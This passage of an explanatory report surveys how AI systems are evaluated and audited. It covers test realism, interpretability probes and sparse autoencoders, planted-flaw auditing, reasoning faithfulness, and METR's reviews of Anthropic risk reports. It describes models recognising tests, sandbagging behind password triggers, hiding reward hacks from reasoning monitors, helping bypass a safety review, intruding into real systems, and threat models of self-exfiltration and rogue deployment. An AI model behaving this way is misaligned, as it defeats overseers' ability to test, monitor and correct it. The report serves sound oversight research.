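Assessors can make tests more realistic by removing giveaway words, supplying believable files and using ordinary accounts. This works only until models learn to notice subtler clues, and assessors can't rely on their own judgement of which scenarios look real, because human raters often disagree. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replays because the model so often recognised the simulation. Realism also conflicts with safety, because a live internet connection is both the most convincing and the most dangerous setting for a hacking test.

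Another remedy is to examine what the model does in real use, much as a car's exhaust can be measured on the road. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that test environments can't be trusted on their own, and that auditors should also observe a model when it doesn't suspect them. Models do seem less suspicious during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in only 0.76% of internal traffic. Steinhardt objects that sampling real use "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". He is right about disasters, because a sample contains only situations that have already arisen, and even one disaster may be unacceptable. Sampling is better suited to checking whether test results for common, minor failures match what happens in practice. OpenAI also tries to combine some advantages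 of testing and sampling by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, to forecast misbehaviour.

Assessors with access to a model's internals can also try to suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested, but there may be more than one. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied the open model Qwen3-32B and distinguished reasoning that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions from reasoning that the user was testing its boundaries. The model's rate of complying with requests differed greatly between the two. Suppressing both could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on which had the stronger influence. The assessor would also be testing an altered model that no customer uses. Suppression is most useful as a comparison with the ordinary test. If failures increase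 when the signal is weaker, the original clean result deserves less trust. If nothing changes, recognition may have made no difference, or the assessor may have suppressed the wrong signal.

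## Reading a system's reasoning and inner workings

To suppress a model's internal signal that it has recognised a test, an assessor must first find that signal among billions of numbers. Interpretability tools can help with this search. They can also provide evidence about why a model behaves as it does, and a correct explanation applies to cases nobody has tested.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how an explanation can help predict a model's errors. The open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and in one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". An assessor who knows that misleading names cause the error can expect it in other programs with such names without testing each one.

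Karvonen and colleagues found that cause by editing the input. Interpretability researchers hope to find causes in the model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes these as the long lists of numbers a model computes between reading words and producing them. A model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer, is another source of evidence, with different weaknesses.

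### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for deception, a researcher might collect 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 deceptive ones, record the activations at one stage of the model's computation, and fit a weight to each number. The probe then gives any new answer a score:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The a's are the activations and the w's are the fitted weights. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. Probes need so little computation that they can run on every conversation. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that this "really simple, really boring" technique works.

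A probe can be accurate on its original examples without detecting deception. If the deceptive answers were longer than the honest ones, it may have learned to detect length. An assessor should ask for results on different kinds of examples, preferably ones somebody else collected. Another check is to fit the probe to random labels. If it learns those just as well, it is probably memorising examples.

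Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cautions researchers about what they conclude from this alone. A stronger test is to remove the information from the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Sparse autoencoders

To build a probe, a researcher has to know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. It deals with the problem that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons take part in many unrelated ones. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

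activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The d's are the patterns in the dictionary and the f's are their strengths. Training pushes nearly all of the strengths to zero. An AI model then reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a label for it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025) reports that Anthropic, which he leads, found over 30 million features in one of its mid-sized models, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, of which 30 million would be about 3%.

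To confirm a label, a researcher uses it to predict where the feature will be active in new text, then strengthens or weakens the feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label implies. A dictionary can reproduce the activations closely and still miss most of the underlying features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from known features. Three of the four leading designs they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The known faults listed by Barez and colleagues also include duplicate features and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

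Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly in practical tests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using them to detect harmful intent in requests unlike those in the training examples. Ordinary probes did better, and the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined other uses, such as spotting poor-quality datasets, and found that simpler methods got similar results. The DeepMind test favoured probes in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. It is weaker evidence on whether sparse autoencoders help an assessor find a problem nobody suspected.

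### Circuits and steering

Circuit tracing follows how features activate one another as a model produces an answer. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". To test the middle step, a researcher can replace "Texas" with "California" inside the model. The model was using that step if the answer changes to Sacramento, but not if it stays Austin. When Amodei wrote, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

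Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its activations while it runs. A researcher can find a pattern for honesty, for instance, by subtracting the activations for dishonest answers from those for honest ones. Anthropic once strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Simple steering can also work better than more elaborate tools, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet as an example.

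A model's confession to a fault is weak evidence if an assessor obtained it by steering the model towards honesty. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench* that models steered this way often admitted to faults they did not have. The assessor should compare the effect with that of adding a random pattern of the same size to the model's internal activity, and then look for the confessed fault in the unaltered model.

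### Searching for a planted flaw

Nobody knows all of a real model's flaws, so researchers test auditing methods on models in which they have planted flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored it during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

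Amodei cites this experiment as practical evidence for interpretability. But the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed. The experiment also included only a flawed model, so it could not measure how often the teams would have mistaken a sound model for a flawed one.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a later study by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations, included sound models. It examined sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. A red team trained two of five models to underperform on certain tests unless the input contained a password. It also gave models harmless but suspicious habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the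 two sandbaggers, using transcripts, prompts and probes. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly accused all three sound models.

A deception probe had correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but it also flagged sound models, and the blue team couldn't tell which flags were correct. In a second phase, the team could train the models. Training on a single correct answer brought out the sandbaggers' full ability every time, but it sometimes improved sound models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training for removing sandbagging but are less confident about using it for detection. They also warn that training may bring out the abilities of a password-locked model more easily than those of a model that has learned to underperform by itself.

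Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing methods on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of one model, and trained the versions not to confess. An AI investigator then used a particular tool to examine each version 16 times, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
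|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many pieces of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only inputs and outputs, with a second AI model writing many different prompts. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions that had learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On versions with stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than ordinary chat. All these rates also overstate how useful the tools would be in practice, because the test allowed ten guesses. An assessor who reported ten suspicions, nine of them false, would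 not be much use to a regulator.

Interpretability tools sometimes found the right evidence without helping the investigator. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Assessors should therefore report how often a tool led someone to the correct conclusion.

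Querying may have done well partly because many of the test models reveal their flaws in their answers. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted biases in medical tasks. Audits that used only queries succeeded more often on models that mentioned their bias more readily (correlation 0.79). *Pando* (2026) compares models whose explanations are truthful, misleading or absent. Querying did at least as well as every internal method when the explanations were truthful, but some internal methods helped when explanations were misleading or absent. These results suggest that interpretability is most useful for models that conceal their reasons, which are also the models that most concern assessors.

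All of these flaws came from deliberate training, so Karvonen and colleagues studied odd behaviours that arose naturally. In one, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review because its instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". An AI predictor read a transcript and judged whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. The predictor did no better with three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, than with the transcript alone. The result held for two models under study and for predictors from three companies.

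The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool describes activations in ordinary language, and its descriptions explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor change the model's activations, so the experiment did not test steering. Their own method of editing prompts and counting the results cost $1 to $2 per investigation, so it is an affordable way to check an explanation from any tool.

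### Interpretability in release decisions

Developers already use these methods before releasing models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, the tool that describes activations in words. One copy of a model turns an activation into text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original. It doesn't directly reward true descriptions, though the researchers found that the text became more informative as training went on.

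Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It helped diagnose worrying behaviours and revealed cases where the model recognised that it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported their main examples with other evidence, such as the effects of changing the prompt. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out that the tool's descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the model that the tool reads, so this check is essential.

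As cheema reported, the scores in Anthropic's later audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 depended on whether recognising a test had affected the model's actions. Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that such an effect is hard to establish by reading activations. An outside assessor should ask how many of the high-scoring cases Anthropic confirmed by experiment. Assessors can practise with the versions of its tool that Anthropic has released for popular open models, but repeating the audit of Claude would require access to Claude's internals.

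### Written reasoning

Anyone can read a model's written reasoning without special tools, and sometimes the model openly writes that it is about to cheat. On very hard tasks, the model probably has to write down intermediate steps, which makes them difficult to hide. But the text is useful as an explanation only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the answer.

Researchers can measure faithfulness by planting a hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Inference-Time-Compute*, added lines such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to multiple-choice questions. If a model switches its answer to D, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning would mention the hint. The result is clear because the researcher knows the cause, but the test covers only one kind of influence.

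*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) describes a test without planted hints, in which a model is asked whether Lota, a town in Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and separately whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, has made up at least one of the arguments to fit its answer. The rate of such rationalisation ranged from 0.04% to 13% across models. These rates are lower limits on unfaithful reasoning, because a model can rationalise without contradicting itself.

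Developers can also make reasoning less faithful by accident. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. The run was small and not part of any product. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

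- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the second figure means that the number of hacks increased by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to leave hacks unmentioned. The exact percentages may not apply to larger models.

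The same danger applies to internal tools. If a developer trains a model until its activations look harmless, the model may learn to pass the tool's checks. An assessor should therefore ask whether any part of training rewarded or punished the reasoning or the readings that the developer now offers as evidence. The assessor also needs the original reasoning text, because several developers show the public only a summary. The assessor should also ask how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, but nobody knew when Google released it because the test did not exist yet.

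### Whether trust requires interpretability

Amodei's case for interpretability starts from the risk that models will deceive people. He compares questioning a model about its intentions to asking someone whether they are a terrorist; the answer may reveal something, but it is unreliable. His long-term aim is an "MRI for AI" that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, including a tendency to lie. In April 2025 he expected this to be possible within five to ten years, and said Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Published benchmarks from 2026 are far from that goal.

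*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which Nanda published in May 2025, argues against a view he once held. He accepts that a deceptive model could behave perfectly in tests, but thinks it is a double standard to rely on interpretability for that reason, because interpretability has equally deep problems. To show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, a researcher would have to know that the search had missed nothing. Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, since it may catch problems that other methods miss. The arithmetic in the opening section supports him, because a second check adds most when it fails in different cases from the first.

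One reply to Nanda's post is that developers train commercial models much harder to sound friendly than researchers train their test models. Commercial models' outputs may therefore reveal less, which would make their internals relatively more informative than experiments suggest. The results in *Pando* are consistent with this, but nobody has shown it for a commercial model.

In *Trust in AI* (2022), Max Shen went further than Nanda and argued that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, whereas the ability to run a model at will is both. His claim about interpretability is persuasive. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a person can understand a mechanism without being able to predict how it will behave in a new setting. His claim about running the model holds for a system that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is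 testing it. It is much weaker for a model that recognises tests, because repeated runs, however many, may never reproduce the conditions of real use.

### What a regulator could accept today

A regulator can give much more weight to a confirmed fault than to a scan that finds nothing. If a probe or a feature points to a fault and the assessor then triggers that fault in the unaltered model, the finding no longer depends on the tool. A scan that finds nothing is evidence of safety only if the tool would probably have found a fault had there been one, and someone has to measure how likely that is.

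| Evidence offered | What it can support | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| An internal sign of a fault | A closer investigation | An experiment showing that the sign affects behaviour |
| An internal sign and matching behaviour | A finding that the fault exists | Enough detail for another assessor to repeat the work |
| A clean internal scan | Very little by itself | Detection and false-alarm rates from blind trials on similar models |
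| Reasoning that describes misconduct | A finding, if the model's actions match | The original text and a record of the actions |
| Reasoning that looks innocent | Weak reassurance | Tests of faithfulness and a statement of how training treated the reasoning |
| A low score on a dangerous ability | A provisional upper limit | A second score after training the model on a few correct answers |

Measuring a detection rate takes more planted flaws than most experiments have used. A method that catches 90% of flaws has slightly less than a 5% chance of catching 29 independent ones in a row:

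0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

To show with 95% confidence that its method catches more than 90% of flaws, a developer would need to test it on at least 29 independent flaws and catch them all. Versions of the same flaw don't count as independent, so even the 56 models in *AuditBench*, which share 14 behaviours, may not be enough. The trial should also include models without flaws, and the investigators should not know which models are flawed.

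Amodei argued in 2025 that governments should not yet require interpretability checks, because it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose how they use such methods. He stands to benefit from lighter rules, but the history of sparse autoencoders supports his caution about mandating a particular technique. If a law had required sparse autoencoders in 2024, companies would have had to keep using them even after Google DeepMind found that simple probes did better. A regulator could instead require developers to give assessors enough access to choose their own tools, and require assessors to publish how those tools perform in blind trials.

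## Building a safety argument and having it reviewed

A regulator with test scores, interpretability findings and company records still has to decide whether together they show that a system is safe enough. A safety case argues explicitly that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and gives evidence for each step. A risk report is similar but less demanding. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they chose the term for *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that the risk met a threshold set in advance.

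### The parts of the argument

A safety case has a top claim, sub-claims that support it, evidence for each sub-claim, and a list of defeaters, which are facts that would make the argument fail. Suppose a developer wants to claim that "this model cannot cause large-scale harm on its own". No amount of testing could establish "cannot", and the claim doesn't specify a version, a setting or a period. Evidence could support a narrower claim, such as "With its current safeguards, this version is very unlikely in the next six months to take unrequested actions that lead to thousands of deaths." The developer would need a separate case to cover people who deliberately use the model to do harm.

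The developer then lists the ways the harm could happen. Anthropic's pilot report covers nine, including sabotage of safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and a model copying itself out of the company to operate independently. The argument also needs a sub-claim that the list is complete, because the rest of the argument doesn't cover dangers nobody thought of. For each danger, the developer can argue that the model can't cause it, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model wouldn't try.

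| Argument | Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't carry out a long harmful plan without human help | Failures on long, difficult tasks, with safeguards off and thorough elicitation | The model underperformed on purpose; it does much better with tools the assessor never saw |
| Safeguards | If the model tried, people or software would stop it in time | Staged attempts to get past the monitoring | Some staff use the model where nothing monitors it; the monitoring misses subtle misconduct |
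| Good conduct | The model would not try | Behaviour in realistic tests and in ordinary use; searches of its internals | The model recognises tests; training taught it to keep bad motives out of its written reasoning |

Several of these defeaters come from a checklist that METR sent to Anthropic, published in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For instance, METR asked the company to confirm that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests at any point in training, and that the model had no abilities available only through tools METR did not have.

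How the sub-claims combine also matters. If a case needs five independent sub-claims to be true and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77% (these figures and the next ones are invented). Alternative arguments have the opposite effect. Suppose that inability, safeguards and good conduct would each be enough alone, and that each argument has an independent 20% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is then:

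0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the model conceals its abilities and motives well enough to defeat all three arguments at once:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008 ≈ 10.7%

Most of the remaining doubt comes from that one shared assumption, so a reviewer should look for assumptions that several arguments share before examining each argument separately.

### Which arguments weaken as models improve

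The inability argument is the easiest of the three to test, but it stops working once a model is capable enough. A developer that relies on it needs to know how close the model is to that point, and needs harder tests for each new model.

The argument from safeguards also weakens if the model improves and the safeguards don't. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it did not expect to give the model higher security permissions than a single employee has. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mostly accepts this as a protection, but notes that a model can presumably look for weaknesses in far more places than one person can. Unlike with inability, a developer can improve safeguards, by monitoring more of the model's work or testing the monitoring against planted misconduct.

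The argument that a model is safe because it behaves well could in principle remain sound however capable the model becomes. But the evidence for it gets weaker, because a more capable model may be better at recognising tests and hiding its motives. Developers usually respond that the model can't yet hide them, so their argument from good conduct depends partly on an argument from inability. If the model got better at concealing things, both arguments would be weaker.

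### The pilot report, October 2025

Anthropic's pilot report dealt with sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk of such a model acting by itself in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe was very low, but not completely negligible. They focused on Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began writing. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes the report as the first thing like a safety case that a model developer had made.

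Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one interaction to the next.

METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of data from earlier behavioural tests, and answers to its checklist, which it was unable to publish. To check the answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it finished its own review, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

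METR agreed that the risk was very low. It listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, but thought none of them affected the conclusion. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was over hidden reasoning. A model might have to write out its plans for complicated sabotage, but METR thought the model could have a bad motive, or recognise a test, without writing anything down. Anthropic's behavioural tests and monitoring would then be less reliable than the company claimed.

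METR also questioned how Anthropic interpreted some of its evidence. During training, detected cheating in the model's code and mentions of cheating in its reasoning had fallen at the same rate. Anthropic argued that if the model had been learning to hide its cheating, the mentions would have fallen faster than the detected cheating. METR replied that it wasn't obvious what pattern to expect. The Google training run described in the previous section gives Anthropic's assumption some support, since mentions of hacking fell while hacking increased, but that was a single small run.

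METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report before publication. Anthropic had first indicated that training put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. An earlier version of METR's review had listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. Bowman and colleagues say that work with both review teams also supported changes to training that were intended to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

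### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating, very low but not negligible. The company argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its assessment had found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. It also argued that the model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans would make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

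METR saw the unredacted report, including five passages withheld from the public, and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the overall rating but marked itself "uncertain" on whether the model could hide dangerous goals. Many of Anthropic's tests used artificial scenarios, which METR expected models to recognise. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it thought there might be more undiscovered. In its own measurements, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

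METR's other major objection was that Anthropic offered very little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do. METR also said it was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody can use that kind of evidence to decide whether to release a model, because it exists only after the release.

Anthropic revised its report, and METR removed two significant problems and six minor ones from its updated review. One of the significant problems was that Anthropic had not clearly stated which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR wanted these stated, ideally as claims that tests could prove wrong. In the correspondence, Anthropic also told METR that its experiments on whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse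 than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to suspect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

### Automated research, May 2026

In May, METR examined a different part of Anthropic's case, on the danger that AI could automate research and development and greatly speed up progress in dangerous fields. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company, so it was not close to automating AI research. Because Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low.

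Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the first step of this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with the survey:

- The most reassuring answer available was that the model was less than 50% likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was zero.
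- Five employees had originally given a more worrying answer. Three had said that replacement was likely within that time, and two that it was already possible.
- Anthropic followed up with those five and not with the other 11. This could correct answers that overstated the model's ability, but not answers that understated it.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no".
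- The survey's title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule the danger out.

METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately, because developers in its earlier experiments had been poor at estimating how AI affected their own work. It added that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing everyone. For example, humans might still choose the direction while AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis.

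METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field. With only the original report to go on, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It expected Anthropic to correct the count, and recommended that future surveys include more participants, use more neutral wording, and let people answer with any percentage.

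### From "very low" to "low", August to November 2026

Anthropic's ratings had already begun to change in April, when it rated the risk from a stronger model, Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, but did not consider them a significant danger at that level of capability. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5, which gave the risk as "low" although the relevant section said "very low". In August it changed the rating itself to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The move from "very low" to "low" doesn't show how much the risk had grown.

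Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes eight main claims about misalignment. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to defeat its oversight. This claim matters to much of the rest of the argument because failing to find a serious fault is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden it. The report's stated limitations include that this claim may be wrong, that models may change suddenly as they grow, that they may recognise tests more than the company believes, and that they may behave harmfully only in particular circumstances.

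METR's review came in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training for good conduct. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also came to believe, from examples withheld from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

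Unlike METR's comments on the pilot, the review could not improve the August report before publication, because the report had already been public for two months. METR had much more information when it reviewed the section on automated research, because Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But it also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

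### METR's assessment of four developers

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote the safety argument itself instead of reviewing one written by a company. The assessment covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four. It designed the exercise to be repeated regularly and did not tie it to public releases.

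METR organised its findings around means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents could carry out, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. METR drew on its own tests of the shared models and public ones, information from the companies, published research, and an exercise in which a red team worked inside Anthropic.

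Agents would need all three to start a rogue deployment and keep it going, so a company could rule out the danger by showing that its agents lacked at least one of them. As noted in the section on testing, METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment but lacked the means for a highly robust one.

"Plausibly" means that the evidence did not rule out a rogue deployment. METR did not say that one had happened or estimate how likely one was. It was reassured about the more serious case because the AI systems were not capable of it, but it expected that reassurance to weaken as rogue deployments became substantially more robust in the following months. It tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

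### Choosing the evidence

The main objection to safety cases is that a developer can make a persuasive argument by choosing which evidence to present. The people who write the case usually know what conclusion their employer hopes for, and they decide which tests to run, which results to mention and which odd results to investigate. Defenders reply that outside reviewers can find what the developer left out, and that developers can list defeaters in advance so that everyone knows what would prove the argument wrong.

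Anthropic's survey supports both the objection and the reply. Anthropic followed up only with employees who gave worrying answers, which is a form of selection even if it just wanted to clear up misunderstandings. METR received summaries of those conversations and saw no sign of strong pressure on the employees. But it also found the missing answer and the loaded wording, which a reader of the published result could not have found.

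Preparing evidence for a reviewer can also expose mistakes. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests, and disclosed three in July. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

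Anthropic's August report also included unfavourable evidence. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses several of its embarrassing disclosures, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and direct training on misaligned behaviour. A company that admits such things is probably not selecting its evidence as ruthlessly as it could, though readers can't tell what it left out.

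Stated defeaters have been useful too, but only when somebody checked them. METR asked in its checklist whether training had penalised the model for writing about misconduct, and its follow-up questions led Anthropic to correct its account of the pressure on the model's reasoning. Anthropic's pilot report also listed the assumption that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. Anthropic left this assumption out of the Opus 4.6 report. METR noticed the omission, which was not among the problems it removed from its review after Anthropic's revision.

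Outside review is a weaker protection when the reviewer sees only what the company wrote, as in October, or when readers can't see what the reviewer saw. In November, METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say that the removals mattered. But it reported that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers had to trust METR's judgment where another expert might have disagreed.

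METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating in all five reviews, even when it found the supporting argument inadequate. None of these ratings is known to be false, so we can't tell from the reviews how METR would respond to a false one. Developers could test this by giving reviewers a mix of sound and deliberately flawed safety cases, much as researchers plant flaws in models to test auditing methods.

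Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that checking companies' safety arguments is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the investigators. The May review supports her view, since METR reached its conclusion mostly from evidence that was not in Anthropic's report. Under her proposal, somebody would still have to decide whether the evidence justifies using a particular model, and that decision needs an argument that others can examine.

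## Checking that a result still applies to the system in use

A safety argument applies to the version of a system that the assessor examined. In its November 2026 review, for example, METR judged the models Anthropic had in July. Anyone who relies on such a result later needs to know what has changed since then and whether they are using the system the assessor tested.

### How a system changes after an assessment

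A developer can change a system's behaviour without modifying the model. It can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation), relax a filter, connect a new tool or change where the system looks up information. It can also change the routing, which determines which of several models answers a request. Brundage and colleagues note that routing may differ between users or times of day. They use "configuration drift" to mean the error of relying on an audit after such changes. If an assessor found that a chatbot couldn't leak patient records because it had no access to them, that finding no longer holds once somebody connects the chatbot to the records.

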